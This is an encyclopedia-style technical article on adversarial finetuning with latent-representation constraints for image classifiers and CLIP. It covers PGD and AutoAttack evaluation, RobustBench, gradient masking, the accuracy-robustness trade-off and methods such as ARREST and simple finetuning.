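# Latent-representation regularisation in adversarial finetuning

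## Adversarial training, hidden representations and the loss of clean accuracy

Latent-representation regularisation is a technique for making a neural network, usually an image classifier, resistant to small malicious changes in its input while keeping most of its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to cause errors. This gives partial protection, but the resulting network makes more mistakes on unaltered images than one trained only on ordinary images. Most of the methods treated here try to reduce that loss by starting from an ordinarily trained network. They continue its training on altered images (adversarial finetuning) and add a penalty when its hidden-layer activations move away from a target, typically the activations that a frozen copy of the original network produces for the same image.

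Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them using a named method and within a stated limit.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ that looks to a person like the original $x$ but that the network misclassifies. The perturbation $\delta$ must be limited, since otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat. This limit is called the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. For images, it usually means that no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$.

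A common budget is 8/255. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide these by 255, so a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets the attacker change each value by up to eight levels. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. This change is hard to see in one pixel, but the attacker can change every value in the image at once, each in whichever direction does the most harm. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 colour values.

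### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Standard training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ small, where $y$ is the correct label of $x$ and the loss is high when the network gives that label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst loss within the budget in its place:

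$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the most harmful change to an image that the budget allows, given the current network. In the outer minimisation, the defender adjusts the network to reduce the harm from that change. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change can fool the network on it, even one found by a future attack. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice the defender trains against an approximation.

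The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, holding the weights fixed. It gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the loss rises.
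3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move each colour value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project (the $\Pi$ in the formula): pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with $\varepsilon = 8$ levels and seven PGD steps of 2 levels each. Suppose a red value of 120 starts at 117 and the loss keeps rising with more red. The first five steps take the value to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth reaches 129, which the projection cuts to 128, and the seventh leaves it at 128. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original. It needs much less computation, but when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large $\varepsilon$, the networks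 overfitted to that narrow set of images and showed no robustness against PGD.

How good is the approximation? They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, yet the losses there clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. (It is a conjecture, and the experiment cannot rule out rare, much worse points that gradients do not lead to.)

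Adversarial training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the images PGD produced. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained this way, reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The same wide architecture can reach 95.2% clean accuracy when trained on clean images. Network size also mattered a great deal, as some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label under PGD training.

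### Latent representations and the distance between them

A classifier $f$ can be written as $f = g\circ h$, where the encoder $h$ turns an image into a vector of activations and $g$ turns that vector into one score per class, called a logit. The vector $h(x)$ is the latent representation of $x$. The split can be made at any layer, but Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* that it is usually made at the penultimate layer, so $g$ is little more than a final linear map.

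Penalising a change in the representation requires a measure of change. Euclidean distance, $\|u-v\|_2$, is the straight-line distance between two vectors, while cosine distance, $1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\|v\|_2}$, depends only on the angle between them. The two measures can rank vectors differently. For example, $(6,8)$ points in the same direction as $u=(3,4)$ but is twice as long, while $(4,3)$ has the same length as $u$ but a slightly different direction. The vector $(6,8)$ is farther from $u$ than $(4,3)$ is by Euclidean distance (5 versus 1.41), but closer by cosine distance (0 versus $1-24/25=0.04$). A cosine penalty therefore lets the network scale all activations up or down together, which a Euclidean penalty would discourage. Suzuki and colleagues use a version of cosine distance with the absolute value of $u\cdot v$, which makes no difference when every activation is zero or positive.

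### Distillation and CLIP

Training one network to imitate another comes from knowledge distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress large models. A small "student" learns to reproduce all the probabilities that a large "teacher" assigns, including those for wrong answers. These are informative because some mistakes are more plausible than others. For example, a photograph of a BMW is far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T>1$ before converting them to probabilities softens the distribution, which raises the small probabilities enough to affect training. At very high $T$, the procedure amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made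 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities.

In adversarial finetuning, the teacher is the reference model, a frozen copy of the original network, and the aim is to preserve that network rather than compress it. The trainer can match final outputs (output guidance) or hidden activations (a representation constraint), which restrict the network quite differently. If $g$ is a linear map from 640 activations to ten logits, the activations can move in at least 630 independent directions without changing any logit, and output guidance does not restrict this movement.

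Several later methods apply the same idea to CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map images and captions to vectors, or embeddings, in a shared space. OpenAI trained both encoders on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. In each batch of $N$ pairs, training raised the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowered that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. CLIP can then classify images "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task at hand. The user embeds the name or a description of each class with the text encoder, embeds the image with the image encoder, and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original supervised ResNet-50 on the ImageNet benchmark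 this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. In CLIP, the latent representation is the image embedding, and the text embeddings take the place of $g$. If finetuning moves the image embeddings while the text embeddings stay fixed, the two can stop matching, whatever set of classes the user chooses.

### How much accuracy adversarial training costs

Suzuki and colleagues report representative results on CIFAR-10 for WideResNet-34-10, a large network common in this literature. After standard training, it has 95.37% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=8/255$ under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy to 44.04% but lowers clean accuracy to 87.14%. The number of errors on the 10,000 clean test images nearly triples, from 463 to 1,286.

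The loss of clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network twice at each of several budgets, once on adversarial examples alone and once on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. Each robust accuracy below was measured against an attack of the size given in its row.

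| Budget | Clean, adversarial only | Robust, adversarial only | Clean, half and half | Robust, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 92.20% | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

Mixing clean images into training mostly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. At 8/255, it raises clean accuracy by about five points and lowers robust accuracy by about four.

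### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the training method may not be to blame for the loss, and they constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be robust without losing clean accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each normally distributed with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, for a tiny $\eta$. Each weak feature alone is nearly useless for predicting the label, but with $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of their average matches it 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. If an attacker shifts every feature by $\varepsilon=2\eta=0.06$ against the label, the weak features follow the distribution of the other class, and the sign of their average is right only 0.13% of the time.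 The strong feature, at $\pm1$, hardly changes.

Their theorem covers every classifier, not only the average. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then robust accuracy against an attacker with $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which the classifier that uses $x_1$ alone achieves.

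The proof is a counting argument. Inputs whose weak features follow the pattern of class $+1$ have label $+1$ in clean data and label $-1$ in attacked data. The classifier is therefore right on an attacked input exactly when it is wrong on a clean input that looks the same. Clean and attacked inputs differ only in how often $x_1$ agrees with the weak features, which is 95% of the time in clean data and 5% in attacked data. A classifier that is wrong on a share $\delta$ of clean inputs can therefore be right on at most $0.95/0.05=19$ times that share of attacked inputs. More data would not help, since the argument concerns the distribution itself.

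Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes lie in real image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, and every test image is at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. These distances are at least 54 levels out of 255, whereas changing both images by 8 levels can close a gap of only 16. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in three other datasets, after setting aside a few duplicated or very noisy images.

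Separation of this kind guarantees that a perfect classifier exists. Data is $r$-separated if examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. An attacker who moves it by less than $r$ leaves it closer than $r$ to its own class and farther than $r$ from the others, so its label does not change. Tsipras and colleagues' distribution is not separated, because $x_1$ sometimes disagrees with the label and normal distributions have infinite tails that overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

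The existence of a perfect classifier is a weak claim, though, because that classifier needs the distance to every possible member of each class, and a learner has only a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets and not the distributions behind them. Two distinct pictures also usually differ a lot in at least one pixel whatever they depict, so wide separation does not make the boundary between classes easy to learn. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed that accurate and robust classifiers might exist for a given benchmark while trained networks still rely on fragile features. The two papers are compatible on this point, and it remains unclear why training does not find the classifier that Yang and colleagues prove possible.

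Their own experiments suggest a failure to generalise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 43.51% of the test images. Its clean accuracy fell from 99.84% on training images to 83.51% on test images, a drop of 16 points, compared with 6 for a standard network. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units during training, raised clean test accuracy to 85.20% but barely changed robust accuracy (43.07%). *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise identifies generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data. This account fits badly with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that, as the training set grew, adversarial training went from helping clean accuracy (most clearly on handwritten digits) to hurting it.

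### The distribution-mismatch hypothesis

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) gave a more practical explanation, proposing that clean and adversarial images follow different distributions, so a network trained only on adversarial images transfers poorly to clean ones. On ImageNet, adversarial training with a budget of 4 levels left EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized network, with 78.2% clean accuracy, against 81.7% after standard training. To test their explanation, they trained networks on adversarial images and then finetuned them on clean ones. EfficientNet-B3 recovered 3.3 of the 3.5 points, and the much larger EfficientNet-B7 ended 0.3 points above its standard counterpart.

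The test is at best weak evidence, since finetuning on clean images should raise clean accuracy under almost any explanation. Their main method, AdvProp, provides better support. It trains on both clean and adversarial images, using separate batch normalisation layers for each kind and sharing the rest of the network. These layers rescale activations by the mean and variance of the current batch. With AdvProp, EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result with that network. Earlier attempts to mix the two kinds of image without separate layers had generally lowered clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues intended AdvProp to improve recognition of ordinary images, not to defend against attacks, and discarded the adversarial normalisation layers after training.

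Researchers working on defences also took up the hypothesis. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, treat the mixing of clean and adversarial statistics in normalisation layers as a separate problem. Suzuki and colleagues, whose method ARREST finetunes a standard network under a representation constraint, extend the idea to hidden layers. They argue that if the two distributions differ, a network trained from scratch on adversarial images will represent clean ones badly. As evidence, they report that the representations of clean test images in an adversarially trained network have a cosine similarity of only 0.255 with those in a standard network. That number is hard to interpret alone, because nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights use the same unit for the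 same feature. One would therefore expect a low similarity even if both had been trained only on clean images.

A shared starting point removes that difficulty. Adversarial finetuning trains on clean images first and adversarial images second, the reverse of the order Xie and colleagues used. The network therefore starts with the representations of an accurate classifier, and researchers can measure every later departure from them.

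## How clean accuracy and robustness are measured

Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass over the test set. Robust accuracy is harder to measure, because an image that survives an attack may still have an adversarial example that the attack missed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Some methods can prove a lower bound, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that this bound is often far below the true value.

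### The usual protocol

Most researchers who work on small images test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so a network sees only 500 training examples of each class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The usual networks are ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, and WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 much wider ones. The perturbation budget is usually 8/255 in both training and testing. The attacks are usually white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute any gradient.

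Measured accuracy depends on the network and on the choice of test images. In the comparison by Suzuki and colleagues, adversarially trained ResNet-18 reaches 84.71% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.4 points below WideResNet-34-10, and its robust accuracy of 44.19% is almost the same as the larger network's. A method tested only on the larger network therefore has an advantage in clean accuracy over one tested only on the smaller. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point from the choice of images alone, so a lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence by itself that a method is more robust.

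### Why PGD alone was not enough

For some years, PGD was the standard test, and each team chose its own step size and number of steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates of robustness to two weaknesses, one of which is the fixed step size. In their experiments, the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, so a 1,000-step attack could be barely stronger than a short one.

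The other weakness is the loss that PGD climbs, normally the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Every term in the gradient approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit leads by 2, so $p_y$ is about 0.88 and the gradient is large enough for PGD to use. Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves the network's decisions unchanged, but the lead becomes 200 and the wrong class's probability falls to about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged, and the network passes the test even though it is as easy to fool as before.

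Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker, by design or by accident, even though adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) with 81.30% clean accuracy. An attack using the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 79.67%, but an attack using a loss that ignores the scale of the logits reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made PGD's estimate much more accurate.

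### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks, with settings fixed in advance, into AutoAttack.

1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then resumes from the best point found so far.
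2. APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. The attack tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, again with nine target classes. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and looks only at the resulting scores, for up to 5,000 queries per image. Researchers call an attack like this black-box.

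In its basic form, the difference of logits ratio is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has logit 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the value is $-2/4=-0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives $-200/400$, which is the same. (The targeted version inside AutoAttack changes the denominator slightly but keeps this property.)

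AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, APGD-CE reduces accuracy to 44.75%, APGD-DLR to 44.28%, FAB to 44.75% and Square Attack to 53.10%. Together they reduce it to 44.04%, which is the figure given for adversarial training in most comparisons. The gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other here, but on a network by Pang and colleagues (2020), APGD-CE left accuracy at 89.48% while APGD-DLR reduced it to 0%.

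Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that use no randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. For the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack that needed far more computation. This is why AutoAttack displaced PGD so quickly. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences, however, and stronger combinations of attacks are possible. For example, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the hand-picked combination with an automatic search over ensembles built from the same attacks.

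### What RobustBench records

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack. Each entry lists the network's architecture, clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, where the work appeared, and whether training used extra data. If another attack has produced a lower robust accuracy, the entry lists that too. The maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of copying figures from the papers.

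RobustBench accepts only networks on which AutoAttack is likely to work. A network must have non-zero gradients in general, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. According to the RobustBench paper, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness on a network that qualifies. Xiao and colleagues (2020) reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one such network, and AutoAttack found 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the gradient-based attacks, which is odd because it has less information. They reran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2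 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

The leaderboard lists a robust network's clean accuracy, but not the clean accuracy of the same architecture after standard training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this baseline for the 186 adversarially trained networks then listed. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 41 networks had a published standard accuracy for exactly the same architecture, and their clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average. On CIFAR-100, the average drop across ten such networks was 14.0 points. According to Bunzel, most papers on robust training omit this baseline, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy cannot tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten.

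### Adaptive attacks and the Feature Scattering failure

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to break thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the defenders had already tried such attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated. AutoAttack is automated by design, but this conflicts less with their conclusion than it seems to, because RobustBench excludes the defences that most need individual treatment. Even so, a good AutoAttack score does not replace testing by someone who has studied the defence and designed an attack for it.

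Feature Scattering is a useful warning here because it also works through latent representations. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) generate training perturbations by scattering the images' features in latent space, using no labels and taking the relations between images into account. They reported 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein found 36.64%. APGD-CE alone would not have revealed the problem, as it left accuracy at 64.42%, whereas APGD-DLR lowered it to 37.29%. Even Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy more than APGD-CE did.

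Suzuki and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-100 network supplied by Zhang and Wang. The network had 73.94% clean accuracy, the highest of any robust method in their comparison, but only 0.04% robust accuracy (four of 10,000 test images).

### One network under five attacks

ARREST, the method of Suzuki and colleagues, has been tested against a wider range of attacks. They report the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 for WideResNet-34-10. CW is an iterative attack that raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one, so it does not depend on the cross-entropy loss.

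| Attack at 8/255 | Standard training | Adversarial training | ARREST | ARREST minus adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 95.4% | 87.1% | 90.2% | 3.1 |
| FGSM | 38.6% | 56.1% | 63.0% | 6.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 6.8 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 6.6 |
| CW, 30 steps | 0% | 46.8% | 53.4% | 6.6 |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 44.04% | 50.20% | 6.2 |

The column for standard training shows that a weak attack can greatly overstate robustness. A network with no defence has 38.6% accuracy under FGSM, but zero under seven-step PGD.

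ARREST's results look like those of a network without gradient masking. Its robust accuracy falls as the attack takes more steps, whereas a network with masked gradients may resist PGD at least as well as FGSM. The CW attack succeeds slightly less often than PGD, so there is no sign that PGD is missing adversarial examples because it uses the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, lowers accuracy only 2.2 points further than 20-step PGD, compared with 1.8 points for ordinary adversarial training. ARREST's lead over adversarial training also stays between 6.2 and 6.9 points across the attacks. Together, these results rule out a collapse like that of Feature Scattering, at least on CIFAR-10. However, Suzuki and colleagues report only the overall AutoAttack result, so readers cannot check whether Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks by enough to trigger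 the warning.

The table does not rule out a weakness that only an adaptive attack would find, and Suzuki and colleagues report no such attack on ARREST. An adaptive attack could ignore the class scores and search for a change $\delta$ that moves the representation $h(x+\delta)$ as far as possible from $h(x)$, or towards that of an image from another class. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found that the hidden layers of ordinary adversarially trained networks remain highly vulnerable to small perturbations, and used this weakness to build a similar attack on the input image.

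Such an attack may be less effective against ARREST than the record of broken defences suggests. The constraint acts only during training, so the finished network is an ordinary WideResNet with no extra component to bypass. And because the classifier after the representation is close to a linear map, a change in the representation causes an error only if it also changes the logits, which AutoAttack already targets. A latent attack would therefore help only where a search guided by the logits misses adversarial examples. But Feature Scattering also changes only training, and its gradients were still misleading. Whether a tailored attack would push ARREST much below 50.20% is unknown.

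### Two summary scores: the Sum and ARDist

Researchers sometimes reduce clean and robust accuracy to one number, most simply by adding them to get the Sum. On CIFAR-10, ARREST has a Sum of $90.24+50.20=140.44$. LBGAT, which guides a network's outputs with those of a standard network, has a Sum of $88.22+52.18=140.40$. The Sums are nearly equal, although ARREST is about two points more accurate on clean images and LBGAT is about two points more accurate under attack.

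Adding the accuracies treats a point of either as equally valuable. Half the Sum is the accuracy a user would see if attackers altered exactly half of all images. Few users are in that position. If attackers altered 1% of images, the standard network would be right 94.4% of the time and ARREST 89.8%. ARREST comes out ahead only when attackers alter more than about 9% of images. (This counts every error as equally costly, and an error that an attacker chose may well cost more.)

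Suzuki and colleagues proposed a second score, ARDist, short for accuracy robustness distance. They plot each method as a point, with clean accuracy $x$ on the horizontal axis and AutoAttack accuracy on the vertical axis, and fit a cubic curve through the cloud. A method's score is its shortest distance from the curve, positive if the point lies above and negative if below. For CIFAR-10 the curve is

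$$c(x)=0.00009877\,x^3-0.3922\,x^2+63.82\,x-2600 .$$

ARREST is the point $(90.24,\,50.20)$. The shortest line from a point to a smooth curve meets it at a right angle, which gives the condition

$$(90.24-x)+\big(50.20-c(x)\big)\,c'(x)=0 .$$

Solving this numerically puts the nearest point on the curve at $x\approx87.03$, where $c(x)\approx48.74$. ARREST is 3.21 points to the right of that point and 1.46 points above it, so the distance is $\sqrt{3.21^2+1.46^2}\approx3.52$. LBGAT scores 2.71 and plain adversarial training scores $-1.50$.

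Unlike the Sum, ARDist weights clean and robust accuracy unequally, and the weights change along the curve. Near ARREST, where the curve is steep, one more point of clean accuracy adds about 0.91 to the score and one more point of robust accuracy adds about 0.41. For AWP, a strengthened form of adversarial training at $(85.57,\,54.04)$, the weights are almost exactly reversed. This weighting is reasonable if the curve captures how hard each kind of gain is to achieve.

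But the curve depends on which methods are used to fit it, and ARREST is one of them. Including ARREST probably lowers its own score, since a least-squares fit bends towards every point it contains, but the choice of the other methods matters more. On CIFAR-100, Suzuki and colleagues fitted the curve to ARREST and 13 earlier methods, among them the broken Feature Scattering network. At ARREST's clean accuracy of 73.05%, the curve gives a robust accuracy of about 11.6%, roughly halfway between ARREST's 24.32% and Feature Scattering's 0.04%. No other method in the set has a clean accuracy above 70.25%. Without Feature Scattering, the curve would be higher at this end and ARREST would be closer to it, so ARREST's score of 7.17 would be considerably lower.

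When one method has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher robust accuracy, as with ARREST and LBGAT, neither score alone can show which is better. One method is clearly better only if it scores higher on both, or if it is more robust when tuned to the same clean accuracy as the other.

### Why CLIP results are hard to compare

The evaluation protocol for CLIP is less settled than the one for CIFAR. The attacker treats the similarities between an image and the class names as logits and increases the cross-entropy as usual, but researchers choose different budgets, attacks and test datasets. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained several methods under the same conditions and tested them on 14 datasets, so their results show how much each choice matters.

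Evaluations of CLIP need much smaller perturbation budgets than those of the CIFAR networks. AutoAttack at 1/255 reduces the original CLIP's accuracy from 62.03% on clean images to 0.05%. TeCoA, which finetunes CLIP to label adversarial ImageNet pictures correctly, has 32.17% robust accuracy at 1/255, 16.57% at 2/255 and 2.49% at 4/255. PMG-AFT, which adds guidance from the original model, does better at the two smaller budgets (33.89% and 17.00%) and slightly worse at the largest (2.26%). Xing and colleagues finetuned every network at 1/255, so the results at 4/255 also test robustness to larger perturbations than those used in training.

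The choice of attack can matter even more. TGA-ZSR, which uses text to direct the network's attention to the relevant parts of an image, had the highest robust accuracy among the earlier methods under ten-step PGD, at 37.93%. Its accuracy was similar under ten-step CW, at 38.24%, but fell to 0.07% under AutoAttack. These figures come from a rerun by competitors, but a gap this wide is a strong sign of gradient masking. It also shows that PGD and CW can give similar results while both overestimate robustness.

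Averages also hide how much robust accuracy varies between datasets. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the robust accuracy of a single PMG-AFT network ranges from 76.79% on STL10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, to 2.59% on Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. The network averages 53.2% on the five general object datasets and 23.2% on the other nine.

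## Adversarial finetuning without a constraint on representations

In its simplest form, adversarial finetuning uses no reference model and no penalty on hidden activations. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, reported that ten epochs (passes through the training set) on adversarial images were enough. The loss does not tie the network to its starting point, so how far it moves depends on the number of epochs and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update.

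### Robust overfitting and the learning rate

Jeddi and colleagues kept the finetuning short to avoid robust overfitting, in which adversarial training past a certain point makes a network more robust on its training images but less robust on test images. When they adversarially trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD kept rising on the training images, but both clean and robust accuracy on test images peaked early and then fell.

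Their explanation is that adversarial training requires a more complicated boundary between classes than fitting the training images alone, because the network must give one label to every image within the budget around a training image. CIFAR-10 has too few images to determine that boundary well, so a network trained for long enough fits the regions around its training images and does worse on new ones.

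To test the role of the learning rate, Jeddi and colleagues finetuned the same pretrained network under six schedules that halved the rate at regular intervals and differed only in the length of the interval. Longer intervals gave higher robust accuracy on training images but lower clean and robust accuracy on test images. This supports the idea that long training at a high rate harms test accuracy. But a schedule that cuts the rate quickly also effectively ends training early, and the experiment does not separate the effect of a lower rate from that of shorter training.

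The method they settled on has two stages, with a "slow start, fast decay" learning rate in the second.

1. Train the network on clean images in the usual way, for 200 epochs on CIFAR.
2. Switch to adversarial images at the full budget, with a low learning rate so that the first updates do not overwrite what the network has learned.
3. Raise the rate over the first few epochs, so that the network adapts faster.
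4. Lower it quickly and stop after ten epochs, before the network has time to overfit.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for ImageNet. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD.

| Dataset | Method | Network | Clean | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Finetuning | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486 min |
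| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | WideResNet-28-10 | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 min |
| CIFAR-100 | Finetuning | WideResNet-28-10 | 68.15% | 23.29% | 486 min |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 h |
| ImageNet | Finetuning | ResNet-50 | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 h |

The CIFAR-10 lead is large, but the two networks have different architectures, and the baseline figures match those Mądry and colleagues published three years earlier. The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence because the architecture is the same. Finetuning gains about six points of clean accuracy there and nearly three of robust accuracy. On ImageNet it gains 1.5 points of clean accuracy but loses 2 of robust accuracy, so the main benefit is the saving in computation.

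Jeddi and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary adversarial training stopped at its peak test accuracy. If that peak comes early, stopping there might account for some of the gain. Suzuki and colleagues later included plain finetuning in ARREST's ablation. Jeddi and colleagues did compare their method with several forms of adversarial training that need less computation. One of these, free adversarial training, uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. It was more robust than their method on CIFAR-100, with 62.13% clean and 25.88% robust accuracy. Finetuning with a larger perturbation budget of 10/255 during training came close to that robustness (25.12%) and kept clean accuracy at 66.57%.

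The times in the table leave out the first stage, standard training, which took about 750 minutes for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. With that stage included, the whole procedure takes about 1,240 minutes and is four times faster than adversarial training. The tenfold speedup applies only when a trained network is already available, which is common.

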